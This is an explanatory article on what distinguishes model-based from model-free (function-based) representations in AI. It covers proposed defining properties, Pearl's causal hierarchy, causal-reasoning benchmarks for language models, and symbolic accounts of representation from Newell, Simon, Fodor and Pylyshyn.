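# Model-based and model-free representations in AI: the properties proposed for explicit models and the lack of an agreed definition

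## The two terms and the six properties

Researchers in artificial intelligence distinguish two ways for a system to represent its subject. A model-based representation describes the subject explicitly, and the system works out answers from that description by reasoning, search or simulation. A model-free (or function-based) representation is a mapping from inputs to outputs, fitted to data, with no separate description of the subject. The distinction appears in many arguments about how to build AI systems and whether people can understand them, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a representation model-based.

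Two programs can predict travel times on a railway in different ways. One stores the stations, the stretches of track between them and the running time on each stretch, and it finds the time from one station to another by searching for the quickest route. The other contains a formula that engineers fitted to a million past journeys. The formula takes two station names and returns a number of minutes. On an ordinary day the two programs may agree to the minute. If a flood closes one stretch of track, an operator can delete that stretch from the first program and search again, but can't make the same change to the formula because it has no entry for the stretch.

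Two computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the contrast its current names. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) contrasted a model-based approach, which represents knowledge and reasons with it, with a function-based approach, which fits a function to data and then only has to evaluate it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) wrote that machine learning worked almost exclusively in a "model-free mode", and argued that such systems cannot reason about actions or about what would have happened otherwise. "Model-free" already had a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, which appears in the glossary of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016).

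### Fitted functions and how to look inside them

The main tool of the function-based approach is the neural network. Training one, in the description of Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, results in a function f_θ with a fixed structure and a number of adjustable parameters θ. The structure is a stack of layers, each with many simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A whole layer therefore computes

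a = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W and b hold the parameters, and σ might be the function that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer takes a as its input. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many times over. Darwiche likens this to students in a physics lab who fit a curve to their measurements, though he adds that "curve-fitting" undersells the rich structure of the functions in today's deep networks.

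Once training ends, the network uses the same weights for every input, but it computes new activations, the numbers in a, for each one. So if a network contains a description of its subject, one would expect the weights to hold what is true in general and the activations to hold the facts specific to the current input.

These numbers have no labels, so researchers often use a linear probe to find out what they encode. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen fact from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that answers questions about photographs encodes the presence of a hat. The researcher runs thousands of photographs through the network, some with hats and some without, and records the activations a at one layer. They then fit a vector w and a constant c so that the score s = w·a + c is positive for hats and negative otherwise, without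 changing the network. If the score also works on photographs that weren't used to train the probe, the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The probe is deliberately weak because a powerful classifier might be able to detect hats even from activations that hold little more than the raw pixels.

A good probe still leaves open whether the network makes any use of the fact. An activation intervention tests that by changing the activations midway and letting the remaining layers run. One way to do it is to replace a with

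a′ = a − 2s·w/‖w‖²

which turns the probe's score from s into −s and changes nothing at right angles to w. If the network now answers as though the hat were gone, the represented fact was causing its answers. If the answers stay the same, the probe may have found a by-product, or the edit may have missed the copy of the information that later layers use.

### Four meanings of "model"

Some of the confusion is about the word itself, since neighbouring fields use it for different things.

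In logic, a model is an interpretation that makes a statement true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies who "he" is and what "them" refers to. One interpretation takes "he" to be Alfonso Arblaster and "them" to be the pigeons in his loft. If Arblaster is in fact killing all those pigeons, this interpretation is a model of the sentence. Outside logic, the same entry explains, modelling a phenomenon usually means constructing a theory that describes it. A set of general statements from which a program draws conclusions is therefore a "theory" to a logician and a "model" to a machine learning researcher.

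Machine learning uses "model" even more loosely, and a "model-free" neural network is a model under both of the following definitions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system adds components such as an interface. The OECD acknowledges that interpretations differ and uses "AI model" for the core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs.

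In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from trial and error which actions bring reward. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter on kinds of algorithm from a 2018 introduction to the field, defines a model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. Given a situation and a possible action, the function predicts what will happen next and how much reward will follow. An agent with such a function can plan by trying out actions in advance, as AlphaZero does when it plays board games. A model-free agent learns without one. It learns directly how valuable each action is, or it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The definition does not specify the model's internal form. The model can be the rules of chess, written by a programmer, or a neural network fitted to experience. In the second case, the agent is model-based in reinforcement learning's sense,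 while its model is function-based in Darwiche's.

Causal inference asks for more than prediction. A causal model in the form of structural equations has a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that gives its value from its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
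- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected (1), the knob on high (3), the igniter pressed (1) and the meat on the grill (1), the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Suppose somebody forces the flame to low without turning the knob. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and solves the rest. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level is still 3. Somebody who merely saw a low flame on a working grill would instead conclude that the knob was on low. The modeller can distinguish forcing the flame to low from seeing a low flame only because the equations show which variables depend on which.

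Pearl thinks "model-free" systems lack a causal model of roughly this kind. Darwiche uses "model-based" more broadly, counting logic and probability in general among the approach's tools.

### The list of 2019

The fullest attempt to say what people mean by "model-based" is a short passage by van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*. The two computer scientists, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took the contrast over from Pearl and Darwiche as a distinction between kinds of representation. They stated that the literature contained no consensus on what precisely constitutes a model-based one. In place of a definition they listed six properties that authors typically ascribe to such representations:

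- *compositional*: the meaning of the model is a function of the meaning of its components;
- *referential*: its building blocks are symbols, and these stand for things in the world and the relations between them;
- *homologous*: the model is put together in a way that mirrors how its subject is put together;
- *interpretable*: a person can understand and trace what the model contains and how it is organised;
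- *symbolic*: the model is not numeric;
- *discrete*: "as opposed to real-valued, continuous and differentiable".

The railway program with its stored track has most of these properties. Its station names refer to stations, and its links connect where the rails connect. The meaning of an entry such as "Dijon to Lyon" depends on the meaning of its parts, so swapping one name changes it predictably. A person can read the entries and see which route an answer is based on. A link is either present or absent, so a training algorithm cannot adjust it gradually. The running times, however, are numbers, so the program is only partly symbolic, though few people would consider it less of a model for that reason.

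The definitions are one line each, and van Harmelen and ten Teije did not state whether a representation needs all six properties or how many would be enough. They used examples to clarify the idea, starting with logical formalisms, from propositional logic to non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. They also listed grammars; knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things; ontologies, which set out the categories of a domain and their relations; graphical models, which show the dependencies among variables as a network; and models from qualitative physics, which describe physical systems in terms such as "rising" or "empty" rather than exact quantities.

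### Why the contrast is not learning against reasoning

The 2019 paper treats the distinction between model-free and model-based as separate from the one between learning and reasoning, which are tasks. In reasoning, or deduction, a system has general statements T and derives a specific conclusion φ from them, written T ⊢ φ. In learning, or induction, it has specific observations φ₁, …, φₙ and looks for general statements T from which every one of them follows. The paper also gives a more recent version, in which learning compresses many observations into a compact T and reasoning decompresses T into particular conclusions, but neither version specifies what form T must take.

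Inductive logic programming systems learn explicit models from data. Given a list of parents and their children, along with some examples of grandparents, such a system might learn the logical rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A person can read this rule, and a deductive program can run it.

Markov logic networks mix the two in another way. They start from logical formulas, such as "friends of smokers smoke", and attach a weight to each one. The probability of a state of affairs x is proportional to exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)), where wᵢ is the weight of formula i and nᵢ(x) counts the cases in which that formula holds. Other things being equal, one exception to a formula makes a state of affairs less probable by a factor of exp(wᵢ), whereas strict logic would rule it out. An algorithm learns the weights from data, and the formulas remain readable.

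Darwiche had made the same point in a footnote. One can learn a model's parameters, or even its structure, and still need complex reasoning to get an answer from it. A fitted function needs only an efficient evaluation, and Darwiche distinguishes the two on this basis. The reverse combination also exists, and van Harmelen and ten Teije cite neural networks trained on the behaviour of a symbolic reasoner until they could mimic its deductions. The two distinctions still largely coincide in practice, since the vast majority of machine learning work, by the 2019 paper's assessment, used model-free representations.

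### What the distinction was for

Van Harmelen and ten Teije listed the properties as part of a larger effort to bring order to a scattered literature on hybrid systems, which combine learning with reasoning. They drew up a catalogue of designs for these systems and checked it against more than 50 papers. In their diagrams, an oval stands for an algorithm that either learns or reasons, and a box stands for its input or output, which is either "sym" (model-based) or "data" (model-free). They needed to distinguish the two kinds of representation in order to label the boxes.

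Hybrids of reasoning and learning systems were attractive because each family seemed strong where the other was weak. Reasoning systems handled exceptions and noise poorly, depended on knowledge that experts had to write down at great expense, and became very slow as the number of possible combinations grew. Learning systems needed very large training sets, often failed on tasks similar to the one they had learned, could give quite different outputs for similar inputs, and made no use of prior knowledge. They were also opaque, in that it is typically hard to extract a chain of reasons that a person can follow. Several designs in the catalogue address this opacity by having a learning system produce symbolic output, from which a reasoning system builds an explanation.

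Opacity has remained a concern. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the report of that name, lists insufficient research into how models function among the obstacles to managing risk. But the 2019 wording makes it hard to test whether explicit models are the remedy. Geffner, too, contrasts black-box learners with transparent model-based systems. If "model-based" partly means "interpretable", that contrast is true by definition, and it is an empirical claim only if some of the other properties define the term instead.

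Van Harmelen and ten Teije label the boxes in their diagrams as data or symbols. They admitted that they had not been able to come up with a crisp distinction between the two, let alone a formal one, and left the matter to future work. Their treatment of the Go program AlphaGo shows the difficulty. A learned component evaluates board positions, and a search procedure uses the evaluations. The diagram puts these evaluations in a "sym" box, although they are numbers.

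There are four competing views of how model-based and model-free representations differ. Pearl and Darwiche hold that a model is what makes it possible to answer new questions, such as what effect an untried action would have. Others hold that a model is built from symbols that a program can combine and take apart by rule. A third view, which has a long tradition, is that a representation is a model if the relations within it mirror relations in its subject. Researchers in reinforcement learning instead classify the learning algorithm, calling it model-based if it stores a predictor of the environment and uses that predictor to choose actions.

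## The view that a model is what can answer new questions

Pearl, Darwiche and Geffner judge a representation by the queries it supports. A fitted function answers only the question it was fitted to answer, while a model also supports answers about situations nobody has observed. On this view, what the model is made of matters less, as long as some procedure can derive the answers from it.

Darwiche describes a machine in which blowing air into a balloon pushes up a lever resting on top of it. An engineer who records the amount of air X and the position of the lever Y enough times can fit a function Y = f(X), which may predict the lever's position very accurately. But the engineer can't use the function to work out what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because it leaves out the mechanism connecting the air to the lever. The engineer could add pinching as another input and measure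 again, but each further intervention, such as putting a weight on the lever, would make the function larger and require new measurements.

Pearl gives another example, comparing a navigation system that reasons with a map to one that gives only a list of left and right turns. When a roadblock appears, only the map can still be used to find a route, as with the flooded railway line. Writing a separate list for every combination of roadblocks would require about 10¹⁵ lists for 50 roads that may each be open or closed, while the map needs only one mark per closed road. Darwiche makes a similar claim about "why" questions, which relates to transparency.

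### Learners and solvers

Geffner applies the contrast to whole programs and divides them into learners and solvers. Both turn an input x into an output f(x). A learner derives f beforehand from data or experience. A solver takes in a description of a problem and computes the answer on request, without a stored f. For example, a classical planner receives a starting situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The same planner can work out how to make deliveries or stack blocks without any training, provided someone writes both problems in its input language.

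This generality means that, in the worst case, a solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers therefore put much of their work into shortcuts that work for every problem. One shortcut is to assume that no action ever undoes anything, so a robot that moves from the kitchen to the hall counts as being in both. The planner can quickly find a plan for this simplified problem and use the plan's length as a rough estimate of the distance to the real goal. It can compute this estimate for any state of any problem, whereas Geffner argues that a learner can deal with a new problem only if it has experience of related ones.

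Geffner compares two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a deep reinforcement learner, needs a lot of training but then reacts at once. The planner IW(1) needs no training but takes about half a second per move. It searches ahead and, to limit the search, keeps only situations in which some feature of the game appears for the first time. IW(1) has no written description of the games, but a solver can use a model without one, and IW(1) does so by trying out moves in the emulator, the program that runs the games.

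*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) similarly pairs solvers with "controllers", which act without a model and have to explore their surroundings instead. Geffner likens the pair to the slow, deliberate and the fast, intuitive processes that psychologists find in human thinking, and thinks a general intelligence needs both.

### Three levels of question

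Pearl's version of the view is the most precise, because it sorts queries by the kind of information that an answer requires. Pearl distinguishes three levels, which later writers often call rungs:

- *Association*, P(y | x), is the probability of y among the cases in which one observes x. A shop can estimate from its records how likely customers who buy toothpaste are to buy floss.
- *Intervention*, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y if someone sets X to x and then observes z. The shop might ask what will happen to sales if it doubles the price. Its records don't settle this, since past price rises may have happened in quite different circumstances.
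- *Counterfactual*, P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and one asks what he would earn if he had finished.

The notation do(x) means replacing the equation for X with a fixed value, as in the gas grill example. To get probabilities, the modeller adds background variables that vary by chance. A counterfactual query keeps the background variables as they were in the actual case and changes only X.

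*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a drug example with invented numbers to show how far answers at the three levels can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

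In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, but giving everybody the drug would lower survival. If a health official gave it to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everybody. At the third level, the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died. One set of equations gives all of these answers, whereas a function fitted to the records would give only the 74% and the 32%.

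### What the data leave open

Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, prove with a very small example that observations can fail to settle the effect of an action. Two fair coins, X and Y, always agree. Perhaps somebody tosses X and turns Y to match it, or perhaps somebody tosses Y and turns X to match. Either way, half the records show two heads and half show two tails, and further records won't help. Now write 1 for heads and suppose that someone places X heads up by hand:

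- if X sets Y, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1;
- if Y sets X, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/2.

Fitting a function to the records gives P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1 in both cases. This predicts the next record perfectly, but it gives the wrong probability for the intervention if Y sets X.

The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of coins. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers n coins in which one is tossed and each of the others copies some coin before it. There are nⁿ⁻¹ ways to arrange the copying, all of which produce the same records, so ten coins allow a billion arrangements. Identifying the right one requires about 30 bits of information that the records do not contain. In a more densely connected family, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables.

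Knowledge of the causal graph, meaning which variables directly influence which, can close the gap. Suppose that Z is the only variable that influences both X and Y. Then Pearl's adjustment formula turns the query about an action into one about observations:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula takes the probability of Y within each group z and weights it by that group's share of the whole population. It also works for the drug, with blood pressure as Z, because blood pressure is the only thing that links the doctors' choices to resistance. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of those without it. Since 23.75% of the population has high blood pressure, the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25, the same as the result of treating everybody. The raw figure of 74% was misleading because about three quarters of the treated patients had high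 blood pressure.

Pearl acknowledges that, in the three-variable case, the graph assumptions behind the formula have no consequences that data could refute, so an analyst has to defend them on other grounds. The analyst must still estimate the formula's terms from samples, which Pearl thinks deep learning does very well. Even on this view, then, producing an answer relies heavily on fitted functions, and the model determines which functions to fit.

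### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem in the coin example occurs for almost every structural causal model with finitely many observed variables, finitely many values for each, and no causal loops. In their causal hierarchy theorem, a higher level collapses to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that agrees with the given model on all lower-level statements also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. The theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

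Level 2 never collapses to level 1, but level 3 collapses to level 2 in exceptional cases. For example, it collapses when X is a fair coin and Y copies it, because experiments then determine the answer to every counterfactual question.

Experiments normally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. One model in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) can represent a treatment that half the patients need in order to recover, while the other half recover only without it. A randomised trial would find a recovery rate of 50% in both groups, as it would for a treatment that has no effect if half of all patients recover anyway. Yet a treated patient who failed to recover would certainly have recovered without the treatment in the first case, and certainly would not have in the second. The paper also proves that no assumption can be statistically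 verified if it would, in general, let people infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments.

The theorem limits what a system can infer from a given kind of data, whatever form of representation it builds, so it is a weaker argument against fitted functions than it may appear. A program that constructs an explicit causal graph from passive records alone faces the same limit as a neural network trained on the same records, while a network trained on the results of experiments has level-2 information. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since researchers can often draw causal conclusions by combining observations with modest assumptions about the graph. The theorem supports Pearl's claim that causal information must come from somewhere, but it leaves open whether a fitted function could hold that information.

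### A function that takes the question as its input

Language models are a problem for the query criterion because counting the queries that a system accepts no longer separates functions from models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It is a fitted function by Darwiche's definition, but its input can include a description of a situation and any question about it, so one function covers an unlimited number of queries. For example, someone can type in the question about the pinched balloon and get a sensible reply.

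One obstacle that Geffner saw in 2018 has also shrunk. He argued that neural networks could not emulate a planner because they took inputs of a fixed size, while a planner has to accept problems of any size. Attention mechanisms, which Geffner mentioned as a possible remedy, now let language models accept texts of any length up to a large maximum.

Darwiche's account allows for this. He wrote that any behaviour corresponds to some function from inputs to outputs, and that what matters is whether the function is compact enough to evaluate efficiently and whether people can estimate it from data. A defender of the criterion can therefore argue that no network of practical size can store a separate answer to every possible question, so a network that reliably answers new ones must work out the answers from something more compact. This argument saves the criterion, but it means that such a network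 would count as having a model even though nobody wrote one into it.

A network can also learn to answer counterfactual questions if they appear in its training data. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) sets up such a task with the equation Y = βX + U, where U is unobserved noise. The network is given a series of example pairs and one observed case (x, y), and must predict what y would have been for a different value x*. The noise in the observed case must have been y − βx, so the right answer is y + β(x* − x). With β = 2 and an observed case of (1, 5), the answer for x* = 4 is 11. During training, the network receives the correct counterfactual values as targets, which no ordinary dataset of observations would contain.

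In 2018, Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. He placed deep learning on the first level of his causal hierarchy, association, along with Bayesian networks that have no causal reading. He revised the argument in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. Language models train on text, he argued, and text may contain information from the second and third levels, intervention and counterfactuals, so the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore". For example, a report of a clinical trial can describe causal effects that a network could not observe in a table of passive records.

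Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a story in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner dead on a captain's signal, asking whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT gave the complete answer that he would still have died, because the other rifleman's shot would have been enough. Pearl still thought the program had no causal model, and predicted that a user who posed a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to start prompting from scratch. He made a related point about reinforcement learning, which he put at "level one and three-fourths". It trains on interventions but gives no basis for judging a move the program has never tried, or for combining two known actions.

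The LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* goes further than Pearl's concession, arguing that a powerful enough learner can acquire causality itself from records of what agents knew, did and got, or from abstract descriptions of causality. But Pearl still held that more data and computing power would not supply the causal reasoning that general intelligence needs, according to a summary of the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026).

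*Better Think Thrice* (2026) repeats the older argument, reasoning that language models train only on factual data and can therefore approximate only the factual part of what a counterfactual question requires. That premise is doubtful for text, because lawyers, historians and engineers write at length about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

### Causal questions put to language models

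Several research groups have tested language models on CLadder, a set of 10,112 questions that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), 3,160 questions concern seeing, 3,160 concern doing and 3,792 concern imagining. Each requires formal causal inference and some arithmetic. Some versions state absurd relationships, such as an effect of ear shape on tar in the lungs, and others use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", to stop models from relying on common sense.

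Early results were poor. GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 62.0%, where guessing between yes and no would get about half. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) later generated new questions of the same types. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 55.5% on these and GPT-5.2 scored 76.3%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the second figure is no ceiling. The scores for some of the question types were:

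| Type of question | Level | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an outcome | 1 | 49.4% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | 1 | 53.0% | 66.6% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 2 | 74.9% | 94.2% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 3 | 63.9% | 82.4% |
| Counterfactual in a system without chance | 3 | 52.1% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy did not follow the order of Pearl's hierarchy. If language models were confined to association, their accuracy should fall from level to level, but GPT-5.2 did better on treatment effects than on correlations. It did badly on one kind of counterfactual, and it did no better than guessing (50.7%) on questions about collider bias, the spurious correlation that arises when one selects cases by a common effect.

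These tests have a limitation that matters for the query criterion. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, the problem statement supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, so the tests measure whether a language model can carry out an inference, not whether it can judge that the available evidence warrants one. In Geffner's terms, the model is given in the question and the network acts as the solver. A high score is evidence that a fitted function can do a solver's work on problems of this size, but not that the network holds a causal model of medicine or of balloons.

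Performance also depends on wording. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counted how often language models treat a question about an action as if it were about an observation. For the three models that took both tests, this error was about three times as common on CLadder as on everyday scenarios, where background knowledge gives some help. More capable models made the error less often. *Vernier* (2026) compared familiar and less familiar wordings of CLadder questions. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, less familiar wording reduced performance most on questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Additional training raised accuracy on the less familiar intervention questions to 100% in both models. The sample was only 200 questions across all levels, and the training did not help another model in the same way. Still, the Qwen result suggests that the original failure was not a fixed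 limit of fitted functions.

### Recall or derivation

Defenders of the query criterion can reply that a system may have memorized a correct answer. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, a causality researcher recalled asking ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer and then whether lung cancer causes smoking. The researcher was surprised that it got both right. But many documents contain those answers, and a system could repeat them without any model of smoking or cancer.

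There is good evidence of recall in one task, drawing a causal graph for a named set of variables. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether language models could reconstruct standard benchmark graphs from memory, and concluded that they had probably memorised several. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that four of five large models could list all seven variables of one benchmark network. Recall was less complete for a network of 15 variables. Gemma-4-31B, one of the four, named only nine of them.

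Other tests suggest that language models do not simply recall the graphs. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model made large errors when given incomplete descriptions of the variables, but did only slightly worse when given full descriptions in scrambled order. A model that had memorised the graph should have depended less on the descriptions. *DMCD* (2026), named after its method for finding causal graphs, ran a similar check and still obtained good graphs, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88 out of 1 on some datasets. It attributes this result to the language model inferring the links from what the variables mean.

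A system that links rainfall to soil moisture because it has read about both is a middle case that neither side's argument handles well. It applies general knowledge to a new list of variables, much as a person would, without having memorised the benchmark or derived the link from measurements. Exposure during training does not seem to be enough on its own, since *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no benefit for causal reasoning from texts that had been in a model's training data. The study could not determine whether the models had failed to learn the causal patterns or had learned them but failed to apply them.

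Recall is a weaker explanation for correct answers on CLadder, because no document contains the probability that zory affects gwet, and freshly generated questions have no published answers. A network that gets such questions right is combining the stated graph and numbers in some way, though it may use a shortcut that works only for familiar types of question. *METER* (2026) uses ordinary passages and tries to exclude background knowledge by keeping only questions that require the passage. It reports that language models stray from what the passage states more often at the higher levels.

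The most direct evidence for a limit comes from *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026). The paper shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do not learn from standard next-word training to base their predictions only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text. In an artificial test environment, neither more data nor larger networks removed the problem, and the networks failed on cases unlike their training data. A different training procedure gave much better results on such cases. The improved system is still a transformer fitted to data, so the experiment indicates that the fault lies in the training method rather than in the system's function-based form.

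## The view that a model is built from symbols

Pearl, Darwiche and Geffner leave open what a model consists of, so a neural network that reliably answers new questions might have one. Writers in an older tradition would also consider the network's internal structure, because for them an explicit model consists of discrete symbols that stand for things, and a system reasons by applying rules to the form of those symbols. Four of the six properties that van Harmelen and ten Teije listed (compositional, referential, symbolic and discrete) describe such a representation.

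### Physical symbol systems

The classic statement of the view is the Turing Award lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), which defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions. A symbol is a physical pattern that can recur in many expressions, and an expression is a group of symbols that are physically related, for example by being next to one another. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. In the railway program with its stored track, "Dijon" is a symbol and "Dijon to Lyon" is an expression. When an operator closes that stretch, a process destroys the expression.

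Expressions relate to the world through designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes that the machine can carry out, so it can write instructions and then follow them. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate anything, so nothing about the pattern "Dijon" has to suit it to the town. Expressions must stay the same until a process changes them, and the machine must have room for an essentially unlimited number of them.

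They propose that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They offer this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and accept that it could be false. The necessity claim is the bold part, because it implies that anything with general intelligence is a symbol system.

Large language models may be a counterexample to that claim. Russin, Williams and colleagues point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024) that these networks write computer programs and produce coherent chains of reasoning, which many researchers thought required symbolic composition, yet nobody designs symbol structures into them. Either the hypothesis is wrong or analysis will find something like symbols inside the networks.

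The physical symbol system hypothesis is only interesting if "symbol" has a strict meaning. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* notes that if the 0s and 1s in any computer's memory count as symbols, the hypothesis claims only that intelligence can be digitized. A language model would then satisfy it trivially.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a stricter meaning and made the best-known argument for it. Their *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. It compares two machines that can both infer A from "A and B".

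Two machines can both infer "A" from "A&B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The tape machine can also get from "C&D" to "C", or from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" to "(A or B or C)", because its rule applies to the shape of an expression. The network needs more nodes and connections for each of these inferences. The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains an "A", but the node labelled "A&B" does not contain the node labelled "A". Relabelling the nodes at random would not change how the network runs.

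Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if it resembles the tape machine in two respects. Its complex representations have parts that themselves mean something, and its processes respond to how those parts fit together. They argue that human minds must be Classical:

1. Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought that it expresses, so anyone who can think the one thought can think the other.
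3. Thinking a thought means being in a state that represents it. The ability to be in one of these states therefore comes with the ability to be in the other, and this needs an explanation.
4. If both states consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and each part means the same in both, the connection is just what one would expect.
5. In a network whose nodes have no meaningful parts, the connection would be an accident. The mind is therefore not such a network, at least at the level at which its states represent things.

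The pattern in the first step is called systematicity. Learning a language from a phrase book would not produce it, because a tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn suspect that animals are systematic too, since it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

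The fourth step needs the condition about meaning because shared words are not enough. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand that a man who "kicked the bucket" has died. The condition also matters for inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower" expresses the same relation each time.

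An earlier argument for the same conclusion assumed that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists rejected that assumption, pointing out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only pairs of short sentences.

The argument is weakest in its step from the pattern to the explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that no other explanation seemed to be available, so a rival explanation would undermine the argument even if all the observations were correct. Symbols also guarantee systematicity only when they are combined with general rules that apply to every expression of a given form. A programmer could write a tape machine that handles "John loves the girl" as a special case and has no rule for "The girl loves John."

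Russin and colleagues recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that suggests how to tell whether a system combines parts or stores whole sentences. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Another has memorised all 100 sentences. The two agree about every sentence. A teacher then introduces a new name, z, in the single sentence "Fz". Only the speaker who knows the rule can understand the other nine sentences about z. Machine learning researchers now run similar tests on neural networks. Passing such a test is evidence that a system recombines parts, but it doesn't show what form the parts take.

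### The three-part test

When van Harmelen and ten Teije published their list in 2019, they had no crisp way to tell symbols from data. Two years later they joined three researchers from the Dutch organisation TNO in adopting a test from a 2008 article by Istvan Berkeley. According to van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, a token has to meet three requirements to be a symbol:

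- it designates an object, a class or a relation in the world;
- it is either atomic or composed of other symbols according to formal rules;
- there are operations that generate new symbols from it, and these also designate something.

In their example, p1 and p2 designate two people and r designates a relation between them. The three tokens can form the complex symbol r(p1,p2). An operation may then produce another complex symbol:

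r(p1,p2) ⊨_T r(p2,p1)

This means that r(p2,p1) follows from r(p1,p2) given a background theory T. If r means "is married to", T would contain the rule that marriage is mutual. If r means "is the mother of", a sensible T would not allow this inference. In logic the operations are inferences, but elsewhere they could be transitions between symbols for the states of a machine.

Van Bekkum and colleagues classify a photograph of a person as data. They argue that its pixels may form an accurate image but do not designate the person in a way that lets anyone build more complex designations and transform them into others. They classify numerical measurements, images, sensor streams and texts as data, and labels, relations and records such as proofs as symbols. On this classification, the sentence "Ann is married to Bob" is data when a program stores it as a string of words, and becomes a symbol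 when a program converts it into married(Ann, Bob).

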